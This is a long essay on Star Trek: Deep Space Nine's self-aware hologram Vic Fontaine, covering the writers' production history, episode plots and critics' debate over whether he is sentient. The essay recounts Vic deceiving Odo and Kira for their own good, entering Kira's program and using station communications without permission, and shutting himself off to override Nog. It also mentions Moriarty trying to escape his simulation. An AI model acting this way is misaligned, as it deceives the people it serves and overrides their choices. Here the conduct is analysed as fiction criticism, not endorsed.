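# "His Way" and Vic Fontaine, the Self-Aware Hologram of Star Trek: Deep Space Nine

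## Holograms in Star Trek and the creation of Vic Fontaine

Vic Fontaine is a recurring character in the science fiction series *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine*. He is a hologram, a computer-controlled figure of light and force fields that seems solid, and he sings in the lounge of a simulated Las Vegas hotel in 1962. The actor and singer James Darren played him from the episode "His Way", in April 1998, to the series finale in 1999. Vic knows he is a computer program and tells the crew so in their first conversation. StarTrek.com's obituary, *Remembering James Darren, 1936-2024*, counts seven appearances, while Ryan Britt's *How James Darren's Vic Fontaine Gave Deep Space Nine Its Heart* counts eight. The extra appearance is probably an episode set in a parallel universe, where Darren plays a Vic who seems to be human.

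Viewers argue about Vic because he behaves like someone with a mind of his own and the series never settles whether he has one. In a later episode, a young officer, Nog, asks whether Vic's control over his own program means he has free will. The station's engineer, O'Brien, replies that he is "an engineer, not a philosopher", which Reactor's *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine Rewatch* describes as avoiding the question. The critic at Jammer's Reviews asked of the same episode at what point an artificial entity is sentient, and found no answer in the script. A reviewer for TrekToday has no doubt that Vic is as sentient as the holographic doctor in *Star Trek: Voyager*.

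### The station and its holosuites

*Deep Space Nine* ran for seven seasons, from 1993 to 1999. It is set on a 24th-century space station near the planet Bajor, which has recently come out of a long and brutal occupation. Because the station stays in one place, the characters' friendships and grudges carry over between episodes more than they did in earlier Star Trek. Through most of the last two seasons, the Federation, the union of planets that Starfleet serves, is at war with an empire called the Dominion. Britt thinks Vic's lounge gave the grimmest of the Star Trek series some relief during that war.

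Captain Benjamin Sisko commands the station. His second in command is Major Kira Nerys, a Bajoran who fought in the resistance. Odo, the chief of security, is a shapeshifter who keeps a roughly human form. He has loved Kira for years but has done little about it. Julian Bashir is the station's doctor, and his closest friend, Miles O'Brien, maintains its machinery. Quark, who runs the bar, is a Ferengi, a species devoted to commerce. His nephew Nog is the first Ferengi to join Starfleet. Ezri Dax, a counsellor, arrives in the seventh season, after the death of Jadzia Dax, an officer whose memories she carries.

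Quark also rents out holosuites by the hour. A holosuite, called a holodeck on starships, is a room that produces simulated places and people. BreezeWiki's *Hologram*, a fan encyclopedia entry, explains that in the fiction a containment field holds projected light in place, giving an object both its appearance and a surface that visitors can touch. A customer can lean on a holographic bar or dance with a holographic partner. The customer chooses a program, the figures in it play their parts, and everything vanishes when somebody tells the computer to end it.

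The regular characters treat nearly all of these holograms as props. Bashir and O'Brien spend their free evenings refighting the Alamo and the Battle of Britain, and neither worries about the simulated soldiers who die around him. This would be monstrous if the soldiers had minds, so the crew's habits make sense only on the assumption that ordinary holograms don't. On that assumption, a hologram answers a question because its program can produce answers, and nobody remains after the game who could object to how they were treated.

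Vic comes to the station as the same kind of entertainment. Bashir's friend Felix wrote the program and sent it to him. Felix had also designed the spy adventure that Bashir plays in an earlier episode, according to The M0vie Blog's review *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine – His Way*. But Bashir promises his fellow officers that this singer is "no ordinary hologram", as Tracy Hemenover's synopsis of the episode records. Vic knows he is a hologram and calls himself a light bulb. He guesses from a look that two of his visitors are married and that O'Brien misses his wife.

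### Self-aware, sentient, person

Much of the argument about Vic turns on three words that fans and critics often use as if they meant the same thing.

*Self-aware* here means knowing, and being able to say, that one is a program. This is the easy case, because the episodes state it of Vic outright. In his first scene he describes himself as a collection of photons and force fields, and as "your basic heuristic, fully interactive hologram". ("Heuristic" is a computing term for methods that work by rules of thumb, and the line suggests a program that can cope with conversations nobody scripted for it.)

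*Sentient* means able to feel or experience something. A sentient Vic would enjoy singing, while a Vic who was only self-aware might just say that he did. Neither property guarantees the other. A dog can feel pain without knowing what kind of thing it is, and a recorded message can include the words "this is a recording" without feeling anything. Many fans use "sentient" more loosely, for any mind that resembles a human one. Avery Kaplan, in *6 Sentient STAR TREK Holograms*, introduces Vic as a sentient hologram who knows from the start what he is. The show depicts this self-knowledge, but it doesn't establish that Vic is sentient. Calling him sentient is an interpretation, though perhaps a good one.

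A *person* is a being whose wishes and interests matter for their own sake, not only for their use to others. Whether Vic is a person therefore affects whether it is morally acceptable for the crew to switch him off in the middle of a song, or to reset his program, which would erase his memory of them. Most people who think Vic is a person think so because they believe he is sentient. But the crew might treat him as a person out of affection, or because they are unsure, without deciding whether he feels anything.

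### Minuet, Moriarty and the Doctor

By the time Vic appeared in 1998, Star Trek audiences had already seen several holograms who seemed to have minds. Some summaries of the series wrongly call him the only hologram who knows that he is one.

Minuet appeared in the first season of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, the series that preceded *Deep Space Nine*. She is a woman in a simulated jazz bar who captivates the starship *Enterprise*'s first officer, William Riker, and then its captain, Jean-Luc Picard, while a group of aliens tries to take the ship. *Star Trek Discovery Explains Why Kirk and Picard Never Trust Holograms* (2019) calls her sentient and describes her as party to the scheme. She seems to know that she is a hologram. When Riker asks how real she is, she says "as real as you need me to be". But her behavior is weak evidence that she has feelings, because the aliens needed someone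 to hold Riker's attention, and a program without feelings could behave the same way if it did that job very well.

Professor James Moriarty is harder to dismiss. In the second season of the same series, the engineer Geordi La Forge wants a Sherlock Holmes mystery that will stretch his android friend Data, so he asks the computer for a worthy opponent. It creates a version of Holmes's enemy who works out that his world is a simulation and wants to leave it. Picard talks him into a compromise, but four seasons later Moriarty is still confined and tries again. Kaplan recounts that Picard finally shuts him inside a simulated universe and lets him believe he has escaped. Moriarty is plainly self-aware and wants something that goes against the interests of everyone who might switch him off, though nobody intended him to be self-aware or to have that wish.

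People most often compare Vic with the Doctor, a hologram who begins *Voyager*, in 1995, as a starship's emergency medical program, meant for use when no physician is available. The ship's physician dies far from home in the first episode, and the Doctor becomes the permanent replacement. At first the crew treat him like equipment. According to Memory Alpha, the main Star Trek encyclopedia, they talk past him and leave the room without switching him off until a crew member named Kes complains to the captain, who gives him partial control over his own program. He goes on to develop friendships and ambitions, and eventually has a legal dispute over his rights as an author, the subject of *Star Trek Voyager Rewatch Author Author* (2021).

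None of these stories provides a test for whether Vic is sentient. Giant Freakin Robot's *Star Trek Never Explains Its Most Overused Trope* criticizes the writers for never working out how holograms become sentient. They don't explain whether a ship's computer that can create Moriarty from a vague spoken request is itself sentient. The Doctor apparently developed a mind because he was running almost all the time, but the franchise never addresses whether any other hologram would do the same if left on long enough. The criticism seems fair, and it matters for Vic because his program later runs around the clock.

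Vic differs from the earlier holograms in how he knows what he is and how he feels about it. Moriarty found out by accident and hated it. The Doctor has known since his first activation, because a medical program has no fiction to keep up, but he resents being treated as a tool and spends years resisting it. Vic is an entertainment character, the sort of hologram who would normally be unaware of the outside world, but Felix wrote him to know about it. He is perfectly comfortable with the knowledge, at least when viewers first meet him, and explains it only with a joke in character: "If you're gonna work Vegas in the sixties, you better know the score." Britt sees him as a more upbeat development of Moriarty, and a commenter in MetaFilter's discussion *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine: It's Only a Paper Moon* similarly says that this series took a more low-key approach to its exceptional hologram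 than the other two had.

### How the writers arrived at Vic

Ira Steven Behr, the executive producer who ran *Deep Space Nine* in its later years, had a lifelong love of early-1960s Las Vegas, especially the Rat Pack, the circle of entertainers around Frank Sinatra and Dean Martin. In *The Star Trek: Deep Space Nine Companion*, quoted by The M0vie Blog, he recalled that during the fourth season he wanted Frank Sinatra Jr. to play "a guy like Yoda" who would occasionally appear in a Vegas nightclub and advise the crew about life, love and the opposite sex. The audience would wonder, "Who is this guy and how does he know so much?" Behr and the writer Robert Hewitt Wolfe drafted a scene. Sinatra Jr., a Star Trek fan, found it funny but wanted to play an alien rather than a singer.

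A year later the writer René Echevarria proposed putting the nightclub scene into the fifth-season episode "A Simple Investigation", and Behr suggested the singer Steve Lawrence, or someone like him, for the part. The character got the name Vic Fontaine in Echevarria's new version of the scene. The script ran long, Lawrence was not available, and the scene was cut after the first draft.

Behr returned to the idea in the sixth season. He recalled realizing while driving that most of the series was behind him and that he was running out of time to do the things he had always wanted to do on it. He now wanted a whole episode in Las Vegas instead of one scene, with songs, and he wanted it to bring Odo and Kira together at last. He wanted the romance because he already knew that Odo would go back to his own people in the finale, and he wanted Odo to leave behind something of real value, which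 he decided should be Kira. In "His Way", which Behr wrote with Hans Beimler, Vic plays matchmaker for the couple.

The producers considered Tom Jones, Robert Goulet and Jerry Vale for the role. Then Behr came across Darren signing autographs at a memorabilia show in North Hollywood. Behr was so taken with him that he wanted to mention the part immediately, but a friend persuaded him that Darren would think he was mad, so the casting director approached Darren instead. Darren was a natural candidate. He had played the surfer Moondoggie in the *Gidget* films and a lead in the science fiction series *The Time Tunnel*, had a recording career, and had flown to Las Vegas in Sinatra's private plane to watch Sinatra and Martin perform.

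James Darren turned the part down three times. In the StarTrek.com interview *James Darren Remains Forever Fontaine*, he explained that a singer playing a singer seemed "too much on the nose", and that he changed his mind only when his agent got him to read the script. Darren disliked reading cold at auditions, so he went over the script about ten times before the meeting and then worked Vic's lines into the conversation. Behr remarked that he had written a line just like that. By Darren's account, Behr caught on after this had happened a few times. When Behr suggested after the meeting that they might still see other actors, Beimler asked whether he was out of his mind, since Vic Fontaine had just been in the room.

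Little of what the writers wanted from Vic concerned artificial minds. Behr wanted an adviser, a setting and some music. The mystery in his first sketch was how a nightclub singer could know so much about love. Even Vic's self-awareness has a practical use, since a hologram who believed he was living in 1962 could not easily have advised a shapeshifter about a Bajoran major. The M0vie Blog also reads it as the writers' playful admission that Vic was a diversion from the main story. The same review notes that he looked redundant on paper, because *Voyager* already had a self-aware hologram in its regular cast. That overlap would have given pause to a writer who mainly wanted to explore whether a program can be a person. It does not seem to have bothered Behr, which suggests that this question was not his main interest.

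In those recollections, neither Behr nor Darren says whether Vic was meant to be sentient. Darren told StarTrek.com that he would not have enjoyed the part one-tenth as much if Vic had only sung, and that he liked being involved in the love affair between Odo and Kira. He came closest to describing what Vic is when he called him "this holographic civilian", while laughing about how odd the singer looked among the aliens. He also doubted that anyone had planned more than one or two appearances. If he was right, nobody in early 1998 had much need to decide whether Vic had an inner life, and the evidence has to come from what Vic does on screen.

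## "His Way": a program that plays matchmaker

"His Way" is the twentieth episode of *Deep Space Nine*'s sixth season. Allan Kroeker directed it from Behr and Beimler's script and later called it the "gem" of the episodes he had made for the series. It drew a Nielsen rating of 4.3, or about 4.2 million viewers. Jammer's Reviews' *His Way* gives the broadcast date as April 20, 1998, while TrekToday's *His Way* gives April 22. Both can be right, because the studio syndicated the series to local stations, and each station chose its own day to air the episode.

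### From the lounge to the Promenade

When Bashir brings his friends to the lounge, Vic seems to know only what he can see of them. Bashir later swears that he told Vic nothing. Vic sizes up the others, then turns to Odo and Kira. He begins, "And as for you two", but sees how uncomfortable they look and drops the subject. Zack Handlen, who reviewed the episode for The A.V. Club in 2014, doesn't think much of Vic's insight into people, but believes it would impress Odo, who finds ordinary social life baffling.

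Kira is about to leave for Bajor, and Jadzia Dax lets slip that Kira will be seeing Shakaar, the planet's First Minister and Kira's former lover. Odo assumes they are getting back together. He has also overheard Bashir crediting Vic's advice for a date with a young ensign, so he borrows the program from Quark and visits Vic alone at night to ask what Vic had been about to say.

Vic tells Odo that he is in love with Kira and afraid to do anything about it, and that she thinks of him as a friend. Shakaar doesn't worry Vic. "I don't care if he's JFK," he says, in a line that The M0vie Blog quotes. He thinks the obstacle is Odo's stiff manner, and he sets out to loosen him up. He seats Odo at a piano that plays itself, in front of a suddenly crowded room, and tells him to act as if he were playing. Odo ends up enjoying himself. Vic then arranges an evening with two holographic women, Ginger and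 Melissa. When Odo objects that Melissa isn't Kira, Vic tells him to treat the evening as practice. Some of this carries over to work the next day, when Odo starts singing under his breath without noticing while he waits in Sisko's office, and Sisko joins in.

Then Vic presents Lola Chrystal, a singer with Kira's face and body, who performs "Fever" and drapes herself over Odo's piano. Vic grumbles that an image of Kira was hard to find. He got one from a spy program of Bashir's and spent an hour removing the Russian accent, which Doux Reviews (2021) traces to the earlier episode "Our Man Bashir". Alone with Lola, Odo almost kisses her but pulls back. He complains to Vic that she is nothing like Kira and that, because Vic programmed her to adore him, even a crime report would charm her. He leaves, saying he is "tired of discussing my feelings with a hologram". When he next meets the real Kira,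 he mumbles that nothing interesting has happened and escapes.

Up to this point Vic has been helping a customer. The customer has now quit, and what follows is Vic's own idea.

Kira is meditating in another holosuite when Vic appears beside her. He has moved himself over from the lounge between sets. According to Green (2004), he is entertaining Dax and her husband, Worf, there. He tells Kira that Odo is "nuts about you" and invites her to dinner with Odo that night. She wonders why Odo doesn't ask her himself. "Because I'm asking you for him," Vic says, although Odo knows nothing about it. She accepts. Vic then calls Odo in his office and claims to have overhauled Lola so thoroughly that Odo will take her for the real thing.

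The dinner goes well because Odo thinks he is talking to a simulation. He tells Kira he has used his work as an excuse to avoid the rest of his life, and she says she knows the feeling. When she shows she knows he enjoys his work, he murmurs, "Well done, Vic." They dance while Vic sings "I've Got You Under My Skin."

Summaries differ on whether Vic reveals the deception or the couple works it out. In Hemenover's scene-by-scene synopsis, Odo exposes the misunderstanding by accident and Vic then confirms it. Kira suggests a restaurant elsewhere on the station, and Odo explains, as tactfully as he can, that she would have trouble leaving the holosuite. She says that he makes her sound like a hologram, and discovers that he believes she is one. Odo asks Vic to tell her the truth about herself. Vic admits that he is good but "not that good", and that Odo has been dancing with "the real McCoy".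 Odo flees. Kira glares at Vic, who says "Don't say it. Computer, end program," and vanishes.

Vic calls Odo again in the morning to argue that he acted for Odo's own good, and Odo cuts him off. Kira tells Dax that she has had a moment of pure clarity. She sees Odo on the Promenade, the station's main concourse, goes after him and insists on dinner, anywhere but in a holosuite. Odo asks sourly whether Shakaar would approve. She answers that Shakaar is only a friend and that she went to Bajor to brief him on the war. Soon they are shouting about whether dinner would lead to dancing and dancing to a kiss, and Odo asks why he doesn't just kiss her now. Kira shouts back, "Well, why don't you?" and he kisses her in front of dozens of people.

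Odo later returns to the lounge to thank Vic, who asks him to keep the program running for a few minutes after Odo leaves. "I feel like singing," Vic says. Odo answers, "Whatever makes you happy," the toast he had drunk with Vic and Lola.

### What Vic is able to do

Vic has a good deal more power in this episode than a holographic singer would need:

- He knows what he is, and can judge people's feelings from their faces. This is how Felix wrote him, and it is what Bashir wants to show off.
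- He controls the lounge. He can fill it with people, make the piano play and bring in guests. Odo came for help, so this falls within what Odo asked for, even if he would never have chosen the piano.
- He can take material from another program and build a new hologram out of it. Nobody asks him for Lola.
- He can transfer his "matrix", apparently the data that make him up, into another holosuite. He enters Kira's private program without her permission.
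- He can use the station's communications. He calls Odo's office twice. The first call intrigues Odo enough to bring him to the dinner, and he cuts off the second.
- He can end his own program by telling the computer to do so. Handlen asks in capital letters how this is "not terrifying".

Felix may have built all of this in or neglected to prevent it, and the characters never ask which. Handlen says Vic breaks into the computer system to find Kira's image, which is a little stronger than Vic's own account of borrowing it from Bashir's spy program. Hemenover's synopsis has no scene where Vic reads station logs or personal files. Vic's power is also oddly limited, since he can switch himself off but asks Odo to leave him on.

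The visit to Kira is the best evidence in the episode that Vic has aims of his own. Odo had given up and gone home. An ordinary holosuite character would have stopped there, because its part ends when the customer leaves. But a program that Felix designed to sort out people's love lives might also continue after the client gave up, without caring about the client. The request to sing is harder to explain this way, because it does nothing for Odo and Vic will have no living audience. Still, it is one line at the end of a comedy, and a singer's program might produce it as a bit of character.

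### Lying to people for their own good

Vic deceives both of his friends, but he deceives Odo more. He lets Kira think that Odo sent him to invite her to dinner, which Odo didn't do, although he does want to have dinner with her. Kira knows she is spending the evening with Odo, but not that he thinks she is a simulation. Odo then finds out that he has been confiding in the woman he loves. Darren Mooney, reviewing the episode for The M0vie Blog, finds it strange that Odo should be the one who is outraged, after an evening of muttering about Kira as if she weren't there. Odo has more reason to be outraged than Mooney allows, because Vic took away his choice about what to tell her and when.

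Vic's defense is openly paternalistic, since he overrode Odo's wishes for Odo's own good. He says Odo would not have come if he had known the truth. He is probably right, but he is also admitting that he lied because he expected Odo to refuse. He also used what Odo had told him in confidence. One commenter at Jammer's Reviews thinks a holosuite adviser suited Odo because it was private and he could turn it off, but Vic could leave the room and talk to Kira. The damage was limited because Kira had known about Odo's feelings for a year, as Quark reminds Odo early in the episode.

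Mooney compares the story to the world of pick-up artists, men who teach other men psychological tricks for getting women into bed. Handlen made the same comparison earlier, and both say Vic is much milder. Mooney grants that Vic never tells Odo to belittle Kira or act tough, and that the coaching is about Odo's own confidence. But Mooney objects that Vic, who never tells Odo to manipulate Kira, manipulates her himself.

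The fullest defense comes from a set of fan essays published for the episode's tenth anniversary. Monro (2008), in *DS9 – His Way*, argues that the pair needed serious prodding because Odo was too ashamed of his conduct during the occupation to make a move, and Kira was taking her lead from him. Mary Shaver, in the same collection, doubts that Vic ever meant the ruse to last. If it had, Kira would have expected the charming Odo of the holosuite to turn up at work, and he would have gone back to running away from her. Shaver argues that the trick had to come out so that Kira would learn that Odo would never make the first move. Vic's behavior partly fits this reading. He confirms the truth as soon as Odo asks him, and he says the next day that it was time for Odo to stop playing around with holograms. But he had let the evening run until Odo blundered, and nothing he says shows that he had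 planned how it would end. Vic doesn't need Kira to stay fooled, as a professional pick-up artist would, so he is closer to a meddling friend who is lucky in how things turn out.

Handlen's larger objection is that the romance is "a one-sided fantasy". Viewers already know that Odo wants Kira, so her decision is the interesting one, but the script keeps her on Bajor for much of the hour and then explains her change of heart with a moment of clarity. The two actors also had doubts about the match. Mooney quotes Nana Visitor, who plays Kira, saying that she was disappointed to lose a deep friendship that wasn't romantic. He also quotes René Auberjonois, who plays Odo, saying before the episode existed that he had never felt the two were meant for each other.

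Shaver replies that Kira is the one who acts in the end. She chases Odo down, rejects his suggestion that they talk in his office and dismisses each excuse he offers. This is a good answer to the charge that Vic wins her for Odo, because by then Kira knows about the trick and could have walked away, but it does little to explain why she chooses Odo, which is what Handlen wants to know. Green adored the episode but admits that it has a "niggling sexism", that Vic talks about women as objects and that viewers never see Kira's feelings change. The episode won her over because its events couldn't be undone. Writers can usually erase whatever happens in a holodeck episode, but here half the crew had seen the kiss.

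Jammer's Reviews praises nearly every scene between Odo and Vic but finds the ending hollow because the romance rests on "a trick rather than a truth". That seems wrong about the dinner, where the trick gets Odo to tell the truth. He is candid with Kira only because he thinks she is a hologram. The review is more convincing about what the couple leave unsaid. Odo had betrayed Kira and her allies earlier in the season, while the Dominion held the station, but the couple's quarrel on the Promenade is about Shakaar instead.

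### Lola

Vic's use of Kira's likeness is harder to defend. In the earlier episode "Meridian", someone tried to obtain her holographic image without her consent. Mooney points out that Odo was involved in that affair and ought to remember what a violation it was. Handlen and a commenter at Jammer's Reviews are both surprised that Kira isn't angrier this time, though Handlen makes some allowance for Vic, who is a program himself and probably wouldn't see the problem.

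A reader replying to Mooney gives Odo credit for stopping, and contrasts him with Geordi La Forge, the *Enterprise* engineer, who became infatuated with a simulation of a real scientist and understood how inappropriate this was only after he met her. Odo does stop sooner, but he says it's because Lola isn't enough like Kira, and he comes back for a more accurate copy when Vic offers him one.

After Odo storms out, Lola asks Vic, "You're a hologram too?" Mooney takes this to mean that she knows what she is, and wonders whether she also knows that her attraction to Odo is programmed. Monro says Lola doesn't believe she is a hologram, but the word "too" suggests that she does. If Mooney is right, Vic has made another self-aware hologram and designed her to want a man who doesn't want her, and he shows no sign of having thought about it. He knows better than anyone on the station what it is like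 to be a program, if it is like anything, yet he uses Lola as a prop, much as Bashir and O'Brien use their soldiers.

The living characters are no more curious. Handlen is struck by how casually Bashir announces that Vic knows he is a program, when this "raises huge questions about artificial intelligence, servitude, and consciousness". He writes that Vic might as well be a genie from a bottle for all anyone in the story cares. Keith DeCandido noted O'Brien's evasion about free will in his rewatch for Reactor. He enjoyed "His Way" and gave it six out of ten, but on reflection he disliked both Vic and the romance.

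Fans who like "His Way" tend to accept the omission. Marguerite Krause, in the anniversary essays, had no trouble believing in Vic because *The Next Generation* had already introduced intelligent holograms, and another contributor enjoys him as a trickster god who brings two clueless people together. A 2015 Trek.fm podcast episode does take up the question, in a segment of about eleven minutes titled "AI and Sentience: An Ethical Quandary". None of this answers Handlen's point about servitude. Vic spends most of the hour working on a stranger's love life, and nobody asks whether he would rather be doing something else. Odo comes nearest to asking in the last scene. He had walked out earlier because he was tired of confiding in a hologram, but he returns to thank Vic and leaves the program on so that Vic can sing.

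## Later episodes: Vic's own life and the threat of a reset

Odo gave Vic a few extra minutes by leaving the program on. In "It's Only a Paper Moon", first broadcast in late December 1998, another customer leaves it on for weeks, and Vic finds he enjoys the extra time.

### Nog moves in

The customer is Nog, Quark's nephew. He lost a leg in battle two episodes earlier, in "The Siege of AR-558", in which Bashir played the troops a recording of Vic singing "I'll Be Seeing You". Nog's artificial leg works perfectly, but he comes home limping and leaning on a cane because of pain with no physical cause. According to DeCandido's rewatch for Reactor, he skips physical therapy, sleeps eighteen hours a day and plays the song until his roommate Jake, Sisko's son, tells him to rent a holosuite if he wants to hear it again.

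Vic sings it for Nog in fifteen arrangements. Nog's medical leave lets him choose where to recover, and he chooses Vic's hotel suite. This worries his family, but Ezri Dax, his counselor, thinks he may be finding his own way to get better. Sisko asks her to make sure Vic understands the situation. The officers treat Vic as they might treat a family friend who has taken in a troubled young man, though Sisko could have asked O'Brien to adjust the program.

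When Jake's date calls Nog a hero, Nog ends up punching Jake, and Vic throws Nog out of the lounge. Vic also lets slip that his accounts are a mess. Nog, a Ferengi, is immediately interested. He discovers that the business is healthier than Vic thought and starts planning a new casino with him. Nog gradually stops needing the cane.

Meanwhile, Vic drops onto the couch one night and announces that he is "beat", which is new to him. In dialogue that The M0vie Blog quotes, he explains that people usually want a song or two, or at most a night on the town, so he has never had to put in a full day. Nog asks whether he dreams when he sleeps. Vic smiles, and Mooney thinks he is hiding that he doesn't know. Later Vic tells Nog that he had never run for more than six or seven hours straight before Nog arrived. Since then he has slept in a bed every night, gone to work every day, read the paper and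 played cards with the boys. He says "I've had a life" and calls it "a precious thing".

Vic's tiredness is weak evidence that he feels anything. Christopher L. Bennett, commenting on DeCandido's rewatch, compares the program to an open-world video game, whose characters keep up daily routines so that the place feels real. Such a program would make Vic yawn at bedtime whether or not he felt tired. His enjoyment is more interesting because it starts to affect how he treats Nog. When Dax suggests that Nog should think about leaving, Vic takes Nog's side and tells her that the kid has had too much reality lately. On her next visit, she congratulates him on his plan, saying that the casino must be a ploy because he would never let Nog live out his life in a holosuite. Vic has no plan, but he stammers that of course it's a ploy. Viewers disagree about whether she is manipulating him, but either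 way he realizes that Nog has to leave.

### Vic turns himself off

Nog says he is perfectly happy here and doesn't want to leave. "There is no here," Vic replies. He tells Nog that the place is an illusion "and so am I", and that Nog is the only real thing in the program. Nog still refuses to go, so Vic shuts the program down and leaves him in an empty holosuite with his old cane.

Nog can't get the program to restart. O'Brien explains that Vic's matrix differs from a standard hologram's. Vic can turn himself off, and he doesn't appear if he doesn't want to. "You mean he has free will?" Nog asks. O'Brien answers, "I'm an engineer, not a philosopher." The joke borrows a catchphrase from Dr. McCoy of the original *Star Trek*, who often protested that he was a doctor. It is also a fair answer. O'Brien knows that Vic can override a customer's command, but that doesn't prove Vic has free will,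 just as a bank vault doesn't have free will because its time lock can keep the owner out.

Vic comes back only after Nog stops fiddling with the controls, according to TrekToday. Nog finally admits that he is scared of being hurt again, or killed. Vic tells Nog that he will die in the holosuite too, only little by little. Nog leaves without the cane and returns to light duty. When he comes to thank Vic, he brings the news that, as a present, he has persuaded Quark to keep the program running 26 hours a day, a full day on the station.

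The shutdown is the best evidence in the series that Vic can put a friend's good ahead of his own. In "His Way" he wanted to bring Odo and Kira together, and he gave up nothing to do it. Here he turns himself off just after saying how much he values his new life, which the shutdown ends. Nobody has yet offered to keep him running, so he has every reason to expect to go back to being switched on for a song or two.

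DeCandido sees less in it. He likes that Vic remains a program, which defers to Nog because Nog started it and does the right thing only after Dax mentions a master plan. "Garbage in, garbage out," he writes. That explains why Vic lets Nog stay, but it explains less well why he then locks out the person he is supposed to defer to. A program written to heal its guests would have sent Nog home when he was ready, and one written to please them would have kept him for good, but Vic did neither. He kept Nog too long while he was enjoying himself, then corrected the mistake against his own interest. This looks a lot like a conflict of interest, and it would be odd for Felix to have programmed one into a lounge singer.

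But none of this establishes that Vic feels anything. A program that gave high priority to its own running time, and higher priority to the welfare of its guests, would do just what Vic does without any experience of loss. His own words don't help much, because he says both that he has had a life and that he is an illusion while trying to talk Nog into leaving, when each is a useful thing to say. A commenter on DeCandido's rewatch suggests that if Vic can decide not to appear, perhaps some part of him is aware while he is off, as Moriarty said he had been for brief, terrifying moments, but nobody asks Vic about it.

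### From a day at Quark's to a life at Vic's

The story began in 1995, when the writers David Mack and John Ordover pitched an episode set entirely in Quark's bar, without Vic or Nog's injury. Ordover recalls, in the production notes that open MetaFilter's discussion, that they wanted the episode to be as cheap as possible to make, with no visual effects, very little makeup and one set to light. In their plot, a Bajoran holiday closed every other business on the Promenade. They called it "Everybody Comes to Quark's", after the unproduced play that became *Casablanca*. The producers bought it, couldn't make it work and put it aside for three years.

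Ronald D. Moore, the staff writer who eventually wrote the script, was especially reluctant to give it up. In a *Cinefantastique* interview quoted by The M0vie Blog, he said that in the seventh season either he or Behr suggested moving the story to Vic's, though he couldn't remember which. They planned to weave several plots together, and Behr wanted one serious enough to support the rest. Moore asked Mack and Ordover for an outline in which Nog comes home with an artificial leg and seeks comfort in Vic's program. By Mack's account, he and Ordover supplied the reason, which was that Nog has post-traumatic stress disorder because he has discovered that he can die. Moore then found that the lighter plots were getting in the way of Nog's, and dropped them.

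Mack says the finished episode bears "only a passing resemblance" to the pitch and gives Moore most of the credit. The pitch followed a bar from opening to closing, and that idea seems to survive in Vic's side of the episode, which begins when he gets through his first full day. The writers ended up with a hologram who never gets switched off because they needed a single location where Nog could hide.

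One viewer complained that the writers were filling valuable airtime with Vic's songs instead of dialogue. Moore, who used to answer fans' questions on AOL, said in a reply reproduced in MetaFilter's discussion that he had chosen songs whose lyrics bear on Nog's predicament, and that storytellers have long used a singer to comment on the action. The title song, for example, is about a make-believe world that would stop being make-believe "if you believed in me", and Vic sings it to Nog, who is starting to believe in him too much.

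Another fan asked whether Quark planned to promote Vic as an attraction or lose money on the new arrangement. Moore said the writers had discussed Quark "using/abusing Vic for profit" and decided against it. He joked that Nog probably pays for the holosuite from the slush fund Sisko keeps for O'Brien's bar tab. Vic can turn himself off whenever he likes, but he can't rent the holosuite he lives in, so he stays on only as long as somebody else pays or Quark lets him run for free. The story the writers dropped would have had to deal with who owns him.

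### The gangsters and the reset

The threat to Vic's new life comes from inside his program. In "Badda-Bing Badda-Bang", broadcast in February 1999, Bashir and O'Brien are trying to persuade him to join their next trip to the Alamo (Green, 2004, *Badda-Bing, Badda-Bang*). The invitation shows that they see him as a fellow player, unlike other holograms such as the soldiers at the Alamo, who are part of the game.

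Then the lounge flickers into a noisy burlesque club. Vic's old enemy Frankie Eyes has bought the hotel, and he immediately fires Vic. O'Brien can't delete Frankie or stop the program. Bashir contacts Felix and learns that he hid a "jack-in-the-box" in the program, a surprise meant to liven things up. The M0vie Blog compares the surprise to erasing a player's saved games without warning. Building it would also have been cruel if Felix thought he had created a person, which suggests that he either didn't think so or never considered it.

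O'Brien could get the lounge back by resetting the program, but Vic would then forget everything that has happened since the crew first switched him on. The only other solution is to beat Frankie within the story, using methods that fit 1962, and the lounge will then restore itself. The crew also needs to hurry, because Frankie and his enforcer beat Vic up. Memory Alpha lists three bruised ribs and a sprained wrist. When his friends suggest a vacation, Vic asks whether they took one when the Dominion seized the station. O'Brien says that isn't the same thing, and Vic answers that it is to him.

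Frankie owes a share of the casino's takings to a mob boss, Mr. Zeemo, who is coming to collect it. The crew plan to steal the money first, in the manner of the 1960 film *Ocean's 11*, so that Zeemo will get rid of Frankie for them. Kira distracts Frankie, while Dax poses as a waitress and carries a drugged martini to the man counting the money. The safe has a different lock from the one Nog practiced on, and Zeemo turns up a day early, but Vic and the others stall him until Nog cracks the safe. Zeemo finds it empty, his men march Frankie out, and the lounge reappears with Vic's memory intact.

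The crew choose a robbery over a reset because they want to keep the Vic who remembers them. A reset Vic would have the same voice and jokes, and probably the same knack for reading people's faces, but he wouldn't know that he had brought Odo and Kira together or that Nog had once lived in his suite.

It is harder to tell whether they want this for his sake or for their own, since people also go to great lengths to save a box of family photographs. The rescue also takes only some evenings, which they plainly enjoy. Mooney likens the adventure to an escape room or a tabletop game. He also quotes Behr, who wrote the episode with Beimler, saying "we just wanted to do a show about helping this hologram". Behr compared the crew's affection for Vic to the way viewers care about *Star Trek* characters who aren't real. That comparison makes the friendship believable, but it doesn't support the idea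 that Vic is a person, because viewers who love Odo don't suppose that he can suffer.

Worf refuses to take part in any of this, pointing out that Vic "is a hologram, and therefore he does not exist". Ex Astris Scientia's *Deep Space Nine (DS9) Season 7 Reviews* finds everyone else's devotion a little odd. It doubts that *Voyager*'s crew would have done as much in their second season for the Doctor, who had to fight for the acceptance that Vic gets without asking.

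Sisko also holds back, but he objects to the Las Vegas setting. "In 1962, black people weren't very welcome there," he tells Kasidy Yates, the woman he is seeing. They could perform in the casinos or clean them, but they couldn't be customers. Kasidy says that neither she nor Jake has ever felt uncomfortable at Vic's. Sisko considers that comfort a lie because the program leaves out what their people went through. She answers that it shows "the way things could have been", and that going there won't make them forget where they came from. He comes around, plays the high roller in the robbery and sings a duet with Vic at the end.

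Behr agreed with Sisko. He didn't want younger viewers to think that black customers had filled the nightclubs of 1962, and he wanted the captain to say so before entering Vic's. Some fans accused Sisko of playing the race card, which Mooney thinks proved that the scene was needed. The scholar De Witt Douglas Kilgore, whom Mooney quotes, values that Sisko is arguing with someone who shares his history, rather than having to explain it to a white outsider. Sisko objects to what the program leaves out of history and never claims, as Worf does, that there is nobody there to rescue.

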